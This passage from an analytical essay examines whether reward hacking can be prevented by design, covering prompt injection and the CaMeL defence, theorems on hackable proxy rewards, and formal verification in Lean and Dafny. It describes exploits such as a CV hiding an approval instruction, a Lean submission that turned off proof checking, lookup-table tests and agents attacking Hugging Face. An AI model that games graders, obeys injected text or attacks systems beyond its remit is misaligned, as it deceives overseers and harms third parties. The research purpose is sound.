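MITRE's standard catalogue of software weaknesses describes missing authorisation as the absence of a check when someone tries to use a resource or perform an action. According to the catalogue's advice on detection, available in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, automated tools may raise false alarms because designers sometimes mean a function to be open to everyone. Tools also have difficulty with custom authorisation schemes. CVE Find's *CWE-862 Detail* says that a tool may find every interface without a check,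 but a person still has to determine whether the omission "violates business logic". This is the same problem as that of the two designers.

The ranking is weak evidence that this problem explains why broken access control persists. OWASP also considers how easily attackers can exploit a weakness and how much damage they can do, and its categories vary in breadth. Injection still has the most recorded vulnerabilities, but that category includes far more than SQL injection, for which a general remedy exists.

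The remedies differ more clearly than the statistics do. A database library can make parameterised queries its default because they work the same way in every application. But who should be allowed to read a clinic's appointments depends on the clinic, so no library can set that by default. The nearest general default is to refuse access until someone grants it, which CVE Find's entry recommends. A forgotten permission then blocks a legitimate user instead of admitting an intruder, but developers still have to write the permissions for each application.

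### Prompt injection and the design of CaMeL

Prompt injection might seem a better candidate for a general solution. It occurs when text that a model reads overrides its developer's instructions. For example, a job applicant might hide a line in a CV telling the recruiter's language model to approve the application. If the model follows that line, it has treated data as an instruction, as happens in SQL injection.

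David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025) that comparing the two attacks is dangerous. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because a database processes commands and values differently. A language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the preceding text, so it has no separate place for data. He concludes that developers may never be able to mitigate prompt injection as fully as SQL injection.

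He describes the model instead as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using its special privileges on the attacker's behalf. He thinks developers can't make the model immune, so he advises them to limit what it can do, using safeguards that don't rely on a language model. For example, a model that is reading a stranger's email should have no more privileges than the stranger.

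CaMeL, a design published in 2025 by researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, puts this advice into practice. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A quarantined model reads untrusted text, but it can't use tools and can only return values. Ordinary software then runs the program.

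Suppose a user wants to tell Bob that a meeting is at 3pm. The privileged model writes a program that reads a chat channel, has the quarantined model find Bob's email address there, and sends the meeting time to that address. An attacker who posts in the channel can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote it never reads the channel. But the attacker can post a false address for Bob. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) also warns that separating the models doesn't necessarily protect against manipulated data.

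CaMeL therefore tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before a tool runs, that tool's policy checks these tags. A policy might allow a message only if the recipient's address comes from a trusted source. The software would then refuse to send anything to the attacker's address, no matter how persuasive the attacker's text was.

It would also refuse if nobody had attacked and Bob's address was correct, because the address still came from the channel. Forbidding doubtful routes therefore blocks some legitimate tasks. Nikolaou and colleagues measured this by running 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, without any attacks. They tested CaMeL and their own extension of it, which checks the program before it runs. Both systems blocked 17 of the tasks, including 6 of the 16 banking tasks but none of the 20 travel tasks.

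### What CaMeL's policies can't decide

These differences between kinds of task may explain why papers disagree about how much CaMeL reduces task completion. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the reduction as comparatively modest and the security as much better than several other defences provide. Garby, Gordon and Sands reran CaMeL on the banking tasks alone for *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026). With its policies on, CaMeL stopped every attack in the runs that finished, but without attacks it completed only 18 of 48 attempts, about half as many as with its policies off. They cite a similar loss for another system, TypeGuard, whose completed tasks on workplace chat fell from 15 to 8 out of 21.

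CaMeL's separation of the two models blocks many attacks before any policy applies. Garby and colleagues examined 144 combinations of a banking task and an attack. In 97 of them, the attack needed an action that an honest program for the task would never include. The separation generally defeats these attacks whatever the user wants, although two succeeded when CaMeL ran without policies. In both cases, the user had asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely, and the privileged model wrote a program that could carry out any instruction in the file.

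In the other 47 combinations, the attack could succeed through actions that the honest program also needed. Garby and colleagues built an agent that can explicitly declare an untrusted value trustworthy, a step called endorsement. This let it complete about twice as many tasks as CaMeL with policies. The attack succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs, both with the same task and attack. The user asked the agent to read a text file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request.

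In both the honest run and the attacked run, the agent opens the same file, endorses what it reads and makes a payment. The records of where the values came from are also identical, so only someone who knows which bill the user meant can tell the runs apart. Blocking endorsement would stop the attack, but it would also stop the honest payment. Garby and colleagues report that four independently built systems failed to stop much the same attacks, which they interpret as "the semantic limit of information-flow defences".

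They also found a different kind of flaw in CaMeL. When a secret determines whether a program changes a variable, CaMeL marks the variable as secret only if the change happens. If the program skips the change, the variable stays marked as public, and an attacker can learn something from its value. This is a leak whatever the user wanted, and Garby and colleagues could exclude it with a proof, but no similar proof could establish which bill the user meant. Their proof covers every program in their language that doesn't use endorsement, though it still allows an attacker to learn from whether a program finishes.

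Security policies can also permit a program that doesn't do its job. In 22 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks that Nikolaou and colleagues ran, both systems allowed the program to run, but it didn't do what the user wanted. As a partial remedy, they use a language model to extract requirements from the user's request, and conventional software to turn those requirements into logical formulas and check them. In one example, the user asks the agent to look for suspicious transactions and change the password if it finds any. A formula can require that the agent can still change the password after checking the transactions, but it doesn't determine which ones are suspicious.

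### The information has to come from someone

In all these cases, the missing information is about what people want. Information theory measures information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If half of all designers allow published labels, a model needs one bit to learn whether its designer does. If 99% forbid them, it needs only about 0.08 bits on average, because a guess that they are forbidden is nearly always right. A model that knows people's shared customs therefore already has much of the information and can make good guesses.

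The total amount of information need not be large. With 20 doubtful routes, each either allowed or forbidden, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sets of permissions, but 20 yes-or-no answers are enough to identify the right one. But the designers would have to know which 20 questions to answer, and an agent that makes millions of attempts can find routes that nobody thought to ask about.

Training also makes it much easier for the agent to learn how the grader behaves than what the designers want, because every run gives it another score. Learning what the designers want ultimately depends on people. A second model trained to catch the agent could search for exploits just as hard, but if one designer would accept a run and another would reject it, someone has to tell the model which designer's intentions apply.

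This limits what any grader could achieve, but some of the worst recent failures happened well short of that limit. The telecom task's designers had already decided that the published labels should not be used, but the ten tests examined only the submitted file, so that decision had no effect on the score.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 are a more serious example. It would have been obvious to anyone at OpenAI that they didn't want their agents to break into another company's systems. A general ban on hacking would not have worked, because the agents were in a cybersecurity evaluation, where honest work can involve attacking computers. The relevant information was which computers they were allowed to attack. The designers could have written that down in advance and made the score depend on it.

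## Do theorems about reward functions rule out a general guarantee?

Even a designer who knows exactly what the task is has to turn it into a score, and the score will usually be imperfect. Researchers have proved several theorems about whether an imperfect score can be safe to maximise. The best-known theorem is negative, but it doesn't prove that general protection against reward exploits is impossible, because its definition of safety is so strict that it also rules out scores that would do almost no harm.

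### Policies and returns

A policy specifies how likely the agent is to take each action in each state. Its expected return is the total reward the agent collects in a run, averaged over many runs. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the reward at the first step counts in full, the reward at the second is multiplied by 0.9, and the reward at the third by 0.81.

Visits to a state can be discounted in the same way. If the agent takes an action at the first and third steps, that action has a visit count of 1 + 0.81 = 1.81. Write F(s, a) for the average visit count of action a in state s. The policy's return is then

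J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a),

summed over all states and actions. This works like a shopping bill, with rewards as prices and visit counts as quantities. The true return J\*(π) has the same quantities but different prices, R\*(s, a). (If a grader scores only finished runs, the state has to include everything that happened earlier in the run.)

### Proxies that can never mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the true return. A proxy is hackable if there are two available policies, π and π′, with

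J(π) < J(π′) and J\*(π) > J\*(π′).

The 20 sorting tests don't meet this requirement. A real sorting function that gets one list wrong scores 19, while the lookup table scores 20 even though it is much less useful.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each room is truly worth 1 point, and the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no set of rooms with a higher proxy score has a lower true value. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone, worth 1 point, above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, worth 2.

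A proxy that ignores differences between rooms can also be safe or unsafe. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives one point per room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy is hackable, since it scores the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, higher than the kitchen alone. The designer can't tell which case applies without knowing the true values.

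### An example with three actions

These safe cases depend on the robot never choosing at random. For example, suppose an agent chooses once among three actions, with proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and true rewards of 0, 1 and 3.

| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Always the first action | 0 | 0 |
| Always the second | 1 | 1 |
| Always the third | 2 | 3 |
| The third 45% of the time, otherwise the first | 0.9 | 1.35 |

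If the agent switches from the mixed policy to always choosing the second action, its proxy return rises from 0.9 to 1 while its true return falls from 1.35 to 1. The proxy is therefore hackable, even though the three actions rank in the same order under both rewards.

The third action is worth twice as much as the second under the proxy reward and three times as much under the true reward. An agent therefore gains proxy reward and loses true reward when it gives up some use of the third action for between two and three times as much use of the second. The switch above exchanges 0.45 of the third action for 1 of the second, a rate of about 2.2.

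### The first theorem

The first theorem of Skalse and colleagues shows that this happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. It has three conditions:

- The set of available policies contains an open set. Roughly, this means that it contains some policy together with every policy that differs from it only slightly in its probabilities.
- Both rewards are non-trivial, so neither gives every policy the same return.
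- The rewards are not equivalent, meaning that they don't rank all the policies in the same order.

Under these conditions, the pair is hackable. Over the set of all policies, the only unhackable proxies are those that assign every policy the same value or rank all policies exactly as the true reward does.

The proof relies on returns being linear in visit counts. In the example, the visit counts are the probabilities of the three actions, so each policy is a point in a triangle whose corners are the three pure choices. Policies with the same proxy return lie on a straight line, as do policies with the same true return. If a line of equal proxy return crosses a line of equal true return, one wedge between them contains policies with a higher proxy return and a lower true return than the policy at the crossing point. Some of these policies are arbitrarily close to that point. The wedge disappears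 only if the two lines coincide, and then the rewards either agree on every comparison or reverse every one.

With more states, the triangle becomes a higher-dimensional shape and the lines become flat surfaces. Skalse and colleagues show that small changes in a policy's probabilities cover a whole neighbourhood of visit counts, so the argument still works.

The proxy can misrank policies even if we consider only good ones. A policy that chooses the third action 97% of the time and the first action 3% has a proxy return of 1.94 and a true return of 2.91. A policy that chooses the third action 95% of the time and the second action 5% has a proxy return of 1.95 and a true return of 2.90. Both policies are nearly deterministic and within 0.06 of the highest proxy return, but the proxy ranks the second policy higher even though its true return is lower.

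The theorem also gives a mathematical version of the two-designers argument. If two designers rank policies differently, no non-trivial proxy can be unhackable for both over the set of all policies, because it would have to match both rankings.

### Finite sets of policies

If the agent can only make one of the three pure choices, the example becomes unhackable, because the rewards 0, 1, 2 and 0, 1, 3 rank those choices identically. The second theorem of Skalse and colleagues concerns finite sets like this one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from their original statement. The corrected theorem applies to any finite set of policies whose visit counts do not all lie on one straight line. For any reward, there is a second, non-trivial reward that is unhackable with respect to the first but not equivalent to it.

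A proxy of 0, 1, 1 illustrates the last part because it gives the second and third actions the same reward, which removes the distinction between them without reversing any ranking. The rewards 0, 1, 2 and 0, 1, 3 don't illustrate it because they are equivalent on the three pure choices.

With only two policies, the visit counts always lie on a line, and the original statement fails. If the true reward prefers one of the two, a proxy that ranks them equally is trivial, a proxy that prefers the same policy is equivalent to the true reward, and a proxy that prefers the other policy is hackable.

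The corrected theorem is of limited help to designers because it establishes only that some safe proxy exists. To check whether their own proxy is safe, they would need to know the true ranking. The theorem also doesn't apply to the usual way of training language models, which adjusts the probabilities of different runs.

### What the theorem leaves open

In the example, the third action is best under both the proxy and the true reward. An agent that fully maximises the proxy therefore always chooses it and gets the highest true return, even if its true return fell at some point during training. The theorem shows that such a fall is possible, but not that training ends badly.

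Hackability also doesn't measure how much the agent can lose, so the following three cases count equally as hackable. With true rewards of 0, 1 and 3, any change that raises the proxy return lowers the true return by less than 0.5, if at all. If the third action instead has a true reward of 2.01, the loss is always below 0.005. If its true reward is −100, maximising the proxy gives a true return of −100.

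The theorem also doesn't show how likely the harmful changes are to occur in training. For a policy that uses all three actions, we can treat the action probabilities as coordinates. Of the directions in which a small step raises the proxy return, only about 6% lower the true return. A small step in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest raises both. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". They add that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts policies with low proxy return and high true return even if an agent would never reach them in training. For example, they say an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way.

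The theorem takes the reward function as given, regardless of whether agents can edit the grader. If a file permission stops agents from rewriting the 20 sorting tests, a whole class of exploits is gone, but the score is still hackable because of the lookup table. Eliminating a class of exploits doesn't require an unhackable score, so the theorem doesn't rule it out.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers must prevent reward hacking by limiting the possible policies or by controlling optimisation, unless they give up optimising rewards. Later work mostly focuses on controlling optimisation.

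### Doing at least as well as a reference policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a weaker definition of reward hacking. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. A proxy must have a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for this proxy has a lower true return than the base policy.

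One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars influence the flow of human drivers. The true aim is to shorten journeys, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, higher average speed means shorter journeys. But when the autonomous cars maximise average speed, they block the motorway's on-ramps, so the cars already on the motorway move freely while those on the ramps wait indefinitely.

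The three-action example does not count as hacking under this definition. If the base policy chooses each action a third of the time, its true return is about 1.33 and the correlation is about 0.98. Maximising the proxy raises the true return to 3.

The main theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues bounds how far things can go wrong. Write π₀ for the base policy, and σ and σ\* for the standard deviations of the proxy and true rewards under it. Then

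(J\*(π) − J\*(π₀)) / σ\* ≥ (1/r) [ (J(π) − J(π₀)) / σ − √((1 − r²) χ²) ].

The first term in the brackets is the gain in proxy return. The second is a penalty for moving away from the base policy. Here χ² is the average, over everything the new policy does, of how many times more often it does it than the base policy, minus 1. (Returns and visit counts are scaled so that the visit counts add up to 1.)

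An agent that always chooses the third action chooses it three times as often as the base policy does, so χ² = 3 − 1 = 2. The theorem then guarantees that true return improves by at least 1.22, and it actually improves by 1.67.

The bound applies only if everything the new policy does has some chance of happening under the base policy. That chance can be small, but making rare behaviour much more common increases χ² and weakens the bound. If the base policy does something once in a million runs and the new policy does it every time, χ² is about a million. With a correlation of 0.98, the proxy gain would then have to exceed 199 standard deviations before the bound guaranteed any improvement.

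This discourages an agent from learning to repeat a rare accident, which is how training often strengthens exploits. But the penalty depends only on how rare the behaviour is, so a legitimate solution that the base policy finds once in a million runs is penalised as heavily as an equally rare exploit. The method therefore works better on tasks the base policy already does fairly well than on tasks it can hardly ever solve.

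Estimating r also requires judging the true reward on a sample of the base policy's behaviour. And because the guarantee is about averages, a policy can have a higher true return than the base policy and still cheat in some runs, as long as it does well enough in the others.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in five environments. In all five, agents did worse than the base policy when trained without the penalty and better when trained with it. In traffic control and a simulation of insulin treatment, the agents trained with the penalty made up about 85% of the difference between the base policy and a policy trained directly on the true reward, but in a simulation of pandemic restrictions they made up only about 16%. These figures are for the best penalty strength tried, and a designer who can't measure the true reward would have to choose the strength in some other way.

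Language-model developers commonly use a different penalty, which compares the probabilities of individual actions. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty of this type can provide a similar bound in general, because small differences can add up over a long run. In the insulin simulation, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy by this measure, yet the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but not for agents that work through many steps.

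Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every true reward that has the given correlation with the proxy, and train the agent to do well under the worst of them. If x is the proxy gain in standard deviations, the true gain, also in standard deviations, is at least

r x − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − x²).

In the three-action example, this raises the guaranteed improvement from 1.22 to 1.33. Like the earlier bound, the new one covers only behaviour that the base policy sometimes shows. Liu and colleagues explain that nothing constrains the true reward for other behaviour, so the worst case can be arbitrarily bad. The bound therefore doesn't cover an agent that discovers an entirely new exploit.

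### Repairing the reward

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a way to correct the proxy, whereas the bounds above leave it unchanged and restrict the agent. The method trains an agent on the current reward, then has people compare pairs of runs, one by this agent and one by a reference policy, and choose the better run. It learns a correction to the reward from these choices and repeats the process. When the proxy has ranked a pair wrongly, the method favours lowering the reward of the worse run, because most known cases of reward hacking involve behaviour that the proxy scores too highly.

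They prove two kinds of guarantee. The first limits the total shortfall from the best possible policy over T rounds of comparisons. This shortfall grows roughly with √T, so the average shortfall per round shrinks. The proof assumes that the true return is a weighted sum of known features of a run and that people's choices follow a standard statistical model. The proof covers a version of the method that explores more widely than the one they tested.

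The second guarantee is closer to the question here. If the trained policy stays the same from one round to the next, its true return is at least as high as the reference policy's. By then, people have compared the two policies, and the corrected reward has to agree with their answers. The theorem assumes that those answers are all correct, that people compare every pair of possible runs by the two policies, and that they judge each run by how far its decisions fell short of the best ones.

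The corrected reward is therefore unhackable in the sense of Skalse and colleagues, but only for a set of two policies, the trained one and the reference. This guarantee is much weaker than memory safety, which holds for every program in the language. A different agent trained on the same corrected reward might still find an exploit.

The experiments also don't meet all the theorem's assumptions, because the simulated people sometimes made mistakes and judged runs by their total true reward. The method still matched or outperformed every alternative in all four environments. In the insulin simulation, however, performance eventually got worse when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained on the repaired reward for longer than they had during the repairs.

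### Errors in the simulated world

An agent that trains in a simulation can learn the wrong behavior even with a perfect reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* studies two models of how an environment responds to actions, such as a simulator and the real world, with the same reward in both. The pair is exploitable if one policy earns more reward than another in the simulator but less in the real world.

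The proof for reward functions doesn't carry over directly, because changing how the world responds also changes the visit counts. The paper uses gradients instead. At any policy, each return has a direction in which it rises fastest. If the two directions don't lie along the same line, some small change to the policy raises one return and lowers the other. Apart from trivial and equivalent pairs, any two models are therefore exploitable on a set of policies that contains an open set. The first theorem of Skalse and colleagues follows as a special case.

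The gradient argument also helps with neural networks. A network usually has far fewer parameters than a complete policy has probabilities, so the policies it can produce contain no open set, and the theorems strictly don't apply to them. But wherever the gradients of the proxy and true returns with respect to the network's parameters point along different lines, some small change to the parameters raises the proxy return and lowers the true one.

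For finite sets of policies, the paper finds no counterpart to the existence theorem for rewards. In its counterexample, every possible model of the environment ranks the three available policies in the same order. No interesting safe pair exists, but using the wrong model to choose among these policies does no harm, because every model favors the same one.

The paper then ignores small disagreements and derives a bound. Let δ be the largest difference between the two models' predictions of the next state, for any state and action, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rewards also lie between 0 and 1, and h = 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter. If the models disagree about which of two policies is better, they can't both prefer their favourite by more than

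h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ).

With δ = 0.001, the bound is about 0.09 for a horizon of 10 steps, 9 for 100 steps and 500 for 1,000 steps. The highest possible return equals the horizon h, so the possible disagreement grows from 1% of the maximum to 50%, although the simulator is equally accurate in each case. Some environments reach this bound.

A bound like this could be useful for a short task in a well-understood simulator. But δ is a worst case over all states and actions, including ones nobody has tested. If a simulated office program responds to one strange command in a way the real program never would, δ is 1, and the bound guarantees almost nothing beyond a single step.

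### Scores that leave something out

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies a result from economics about employees who neglect the parts of their job that nobody measures. In the paper's model, the quality of work has N dimensions, and the evaluation covers only K < N of them. The agent has limited effort to divide among the dimensions. It responds partly to the score and partly to what the designer wants, and a number λ between 0 and 1 gives the weight on the score.

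Suppose a program should be correct and readable, both matter equally, and the grader checks only correctness. The agent has one unit of effort, and spending e of it on either quality produces √e units of that quality. An equal split is best and gives a total value of √0.5 + √0.5 ≈ 1.41. If λ = 0.5 and the grader gives correctness the same weight as the designer does, the agent spends 80% of its effort on correctness and 20% on readability, which lowers the total value to 1.34, a loss of about 5%. At λ = 0.9, the agent spends 99% of its effort on correctness, and the loss is 23%.

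Wang and Huang prove that some loss always occurs if the score ignores something important (K < N) and the agent responds to the score (λ > 0). They call reward hacking "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". Their proof seems correct, but most of the conclusion is already in those two assumptions. The theorem doesn't give a minimum loss that applies to every task, and the loss can be very small if λ is small.

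They also argue that a single overall score can't solve the problem, because it compresses all N dimensions into one number. But this compression does no harm if the score gives each quality the right weight. In the example, if the grader reported only the sum of correctness and readability, an agent that maximised this sum would divide its effort equally, and nothing would be lost. This agrees with the theorem of Skalse and colleagues that a single-number proxy is unhackable if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does.

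The second theorem is about agents with many tools. Each tool adds at least one dimension of quality, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If all pairs interact, 10 tools create at least 55 dimensions and 100 tools at least 5,050. A developer who runs three checks per tool covers at most 55% of the dimensions with 10 tools and 6% with 100. The covered share approaches zero as the number of tools grows, unless the number of checks grows at least as fast as the square of the number of tools.

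The proof assumes that covering each additional dimension takes at least some fixed amount of effort. A property that eliminates a whole class of failures breaks that assumption. A program with 100 functions has 4,950 pairs of functions, and in C a memory error in one function can corrupt the data of any other. In Rust, one rule about memory access covers all the pairs, so nobody writes a separate check for each. Similarly, a rule that keeps agents away from the grader's files doesn't become more complicated with each new tool if the operating system enforces it for every process. The theorem is more convincing for qualities that need a separate judgement each time, such as whether an agent sensibly used one tool's output as the input to another.

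Wang and Huang only conjecture what happens when an agent can weaken the evaluation itself. They acknowledge that their model doesn't apply if the evaluation covers every dimension of quality. They consider such coverage technically possible in formal verification but unrealistic for AI in general.

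## Does writing the task as a formal specification close the gap?

Some tasks can be scored perfectly. If a designer wants a proof of a mathematical statement, and a program can reliably tell valid proofs from invalid ones, then every answer that passes is correct. The agent can't raise its score without doing the task, however long it searches and whatever method it uses. The same approach works for software. The designer specifies in logic what a program must do, and the agent submits a program with a proof that it meets the specification.

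Writing the task as a formal specification is the best case for removing reward exploits by construction. It needs a checker that accepts no invalid proofs and a statement that expresses what the designer wants. Existing checkers come close to meeting the first requirement, but the second is much harder to meet.

### How a small program checks a large proof

Lean, the proof language from the first section, treats a statement as a type, like "whole number" or "text" in an ordinary programming language, and a proof as an object of that type. Suppose a library contains an object f that turns any proof that n is divisible by 4 into a proof that n is even. If an agent has a proof a that n is divisible by 4, applying f to a gives a proof that n is even. Write A for "n is divisible by 4" and B for "n is even". The rule behind this step is

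if f : A → B and a : A, then f(a) : B.

If a proves only that n is divisible by 3, its type doesn't match what f expects, and Lean rejects the step.

A proof in Lean can have millions of steps, but each must follow a fixed set of rules. A small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks the finished proof against these rules, regardless of how the agent found it. The software that searches for proofs can therefore be faulty or malicious without getting a false statement accepted.

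Long training can find even very rare exploits, but an error-free kernel never accepts an invalid proof. The property it checks, that the answer contains a valid proof of the given statement, is also general. It is the same in number theory and in sorting, and only the statement changes.

### A build that skipped the check

The invalid Lean proof from the first section earned full reward because the grader treated a successful build as evidence of a proof. A Lean source file can change how Lean processes that file, so the submission could include a setting to turn off the kernel check, which let an object of the wrong type pass as the proof.

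A quick patch would reject any submission that mentions this setting. Zheng and colleagues object that the patch addresses one symptom and doesn't settle what else in a submission may influence the grader.

Lean's reference manual distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, and it classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. A malicious submission can declare the theorem itself as an axiom, which is a statement Lean accepts without proof, and then prove the theorem in one line. Building a Lean project can also run arbitrary code from the submission, and that code can change how Lean interprets the theorem, so that the proof establishes something else.

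For such cases the manual recommends the tool comparator. A trustworthy person first writes the theorem in a file that the agent can't alter. Comparator builds the submission in a sandbox and exports the finished proof as data. Outside the sandbox, it runs the proof through the kernel and checks that the theorem matches the one in the trusted file. Its configuration, shown on Lean's package index Reservoir, also lists the permitted axioms, normally the three standard ones.

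The software that reads the exported proof now treats it as data and not as commands, just as a database treats a visitor's text in a parameterised query. The agent's setting would not affect the kernel outside the sandbox, and that kernel would reject the invalid object. This restores the guarantee for the statement in the trusted file. Reservoir's *lean eval*, a benchmark for theorem provers, already uses comparator in this way.

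### Errors in the kernel

Comparator still relies on the kernel, and Lean's developers fixed two kernel bugs within a week in July 2026. Both let a hostile program make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, including false ones. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean's release note of 22 July. Only code running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it, so it didn't affect comparator. The second bug did affect comparator, according to Lean's note of 28 July.

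An account of the second bug, *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, explains that the official kernel dropped certain parts of a definition before checking their types. It therefore accepted a false result about the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. A week-old version of nanoda, a kernel written independently by another developer, also accepted the result because of an unrelated bug.

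Comparator can run both kernels. According to its documentation on Reservoir, the guarantee then requires only one of them to be correct, but neither was correct until the fixes.

These were programming errors, not flaws in Lean's logic, and repairing a kernel removes the error for every theorem. But training an agent on problems it can't solve would reinforce any run that found another such error. Using more kernels makes this less likely. Slides from Lean (2026) list kernels written in C++, Rust and Lean itself, and note that disagreements between them expose bugs that no single kernel would catch.

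### What "in order" leaves out

In the sorting task, the designer could replace the 20 tests with a specification. A first attempt might require only that the output be in order:

out[i] ≤ out[j] whenever i < j.

A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order. The designer can add requirements one at a time:

| The output must also | A useless program that still passes |
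|---|---|
| (nothing further) | Returns an empty list |
| Have the same length as the input | Returns the right number of zeros |
| Contain only numbers from the input | Repeats the first number |
| Contain each number exactly as often as the input does | None |

The last requirement makes the output a rearrangement of the input. A list of numbers has only one ordered rearrangement, so each input now has exactly one correct output.

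This specification also eliminates the lookup table. A proof has to cover every possible list, so none exists for a program that stores only 20 answers, or for one that sorts up to ten numbers and returns longer lists unchanged. Protecting the grader's files did nothing against these exploits. The specification excludes the whole class of exploits that rely on the grader testing only some inputs, which is a large class, and nobody has to think of them individually.

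The specification still doesn't cover speed. A program could meet it by trying every rearrangement until it found one in order. A list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rearrangements, so at a billion per second the search could take about 77 years. A program could also meet the specification while deleting the user's files. A designer can limit the number of steps and forbid changes to files, but has to think of these requirements first.

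Verified software has had such omissions. A discussion posted by bumbledraven (2026), *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug*, concerns a program with two bugs that its proofs didn't cover. One made the program vulnerable to a denial-of-service attack, which the specification didn't address. The other was a memory overflow in the C++ code that runs Lean programs.

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) defines in general terms how a specification can go wrong. Let I be the set of input-output pairs that the designer would accept, and F the set that the formal specification accepts. The specification is sound if F ⊆ I and complete if I ⊆ F. A proof guarantees that all of a program's input-output pairs lie in F. If some of them lie outside I, the program is wrong, but even a perfect checker will accept it. An incomplete specification rejects some honest work.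 Examining F alone cannot establish I, because two designers can want different things from the same specification.

### Programs that pass weak specifications

Dafny is a programming language in which developers specify what each method (a named piece of code) must do, and an automatic prover checks that it does. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) tested such specifications from two benchmarks. It calls a specification strong if it allows exactly one output for every valid input, and weak if it allows more than one for some input.

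To prove that a specification is weak, the tool makes small changes to the program and keeps the versions that Dafny still accepts. It then looks for an input on which one of them gives a different answer. One method was supposed to compute the smallest number of rungs to add to a ladder to make it climbable, but its specification required only that the result not be negative. A program that always returned 0 met this specification, although the original program returned 462 for a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1.

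To prove that a specification is strong, the tool writes a short program that calls the method twice with the same input. Dafny then has to prove that the two results are equal, using the method's specification but not its code. A successful proof shows that the specification allows only one output for each input.

For one of the benchmarks, VeriEquivBench, a language model was asked to write a strong and a weak specification for each problem. In files with a single method, 70.2% of the specifications labelled strong were actually weak. People labelled the specifications in the other benchmark, Dafny-Synthesis, more accurately. Their labels differed from the proven ones for 20 of 218 methods, and in 19 of those they had called a weak specification strong.

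A weak specification isn't necessarily a mistake. If a program sorts customers by age, it may not matter which of two 40-year-olds comes first. And a strong specification can be wrong. Requiring the numbers in descending order also determines a single output, but not the intended one if the designer wants ascending order. Silva and colleagues make the same distinction between allowing only one behaviour and allowing the intended one.

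Experts also write specifications that are too weak. Silva and colleagues describe one for IronFleet, a verified distributed system written in Dafny. The program carried out each request exactly once, but its specification didn't require this. When other researchers disabled the code that removes duplicate requests, the program still passed verification.

A reported verification rate can include programs whose results were never specified. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an earlier method in which a language model writes programs in Dafny. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those accepted had no postcondition, the part of a specification that describes the result. Dafny had checked properties such as whether these programs would finish, but not whether their answers were correct.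 The example in the method's prompt had no postcondition either, so this wasn't gaming.

Vempaty and colleagues' system requires every component to have a postcondition that refers to a separate specification. Even so, 11.48% of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 14.82% on another. They caution that a failed test doesn't prove the specification was at fault.

A model that writes its own specification could also cheat by making it trivial. *Re:Form* (2025), a study of models trained to write Dafny, found little of this. Of 115 failures, 60 had specifications that were too weak, 51 had proofs that failed, and 4 had trivial specifications. Most of the failures look like ordinary errors. But a model that chooses its own specification sets the standard it has to meet, so a low rate of cheating in one study isn't a safeguard.

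Requiring proofs also makes it much harder for honest work to earn credit, because a correct program without a proof gets none. On the second benchmark, Vempaty and colleagues' system completed the whole process in 7.79% of 6,870 attempts. The best earlier result they cite, by GPT-5.5, was 5.51%. According to their introduction, frontier models pass the tests on 60% to 90% of similar problems when no proof is required. Newer models may narrow this difference, but training on such tasks would give few rewards until they do.

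### Translating mathematics

Mathematical problems usually begin in ordinary language, and developers increasingly use models to translate them into Lean. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the example of a theorem that a continuous function f on a compact set, such as the numbers from 0 to 1, reaches a maximum. This means that some point x in the set satisfies f(y) ≤ f(x) for every point y in the set.

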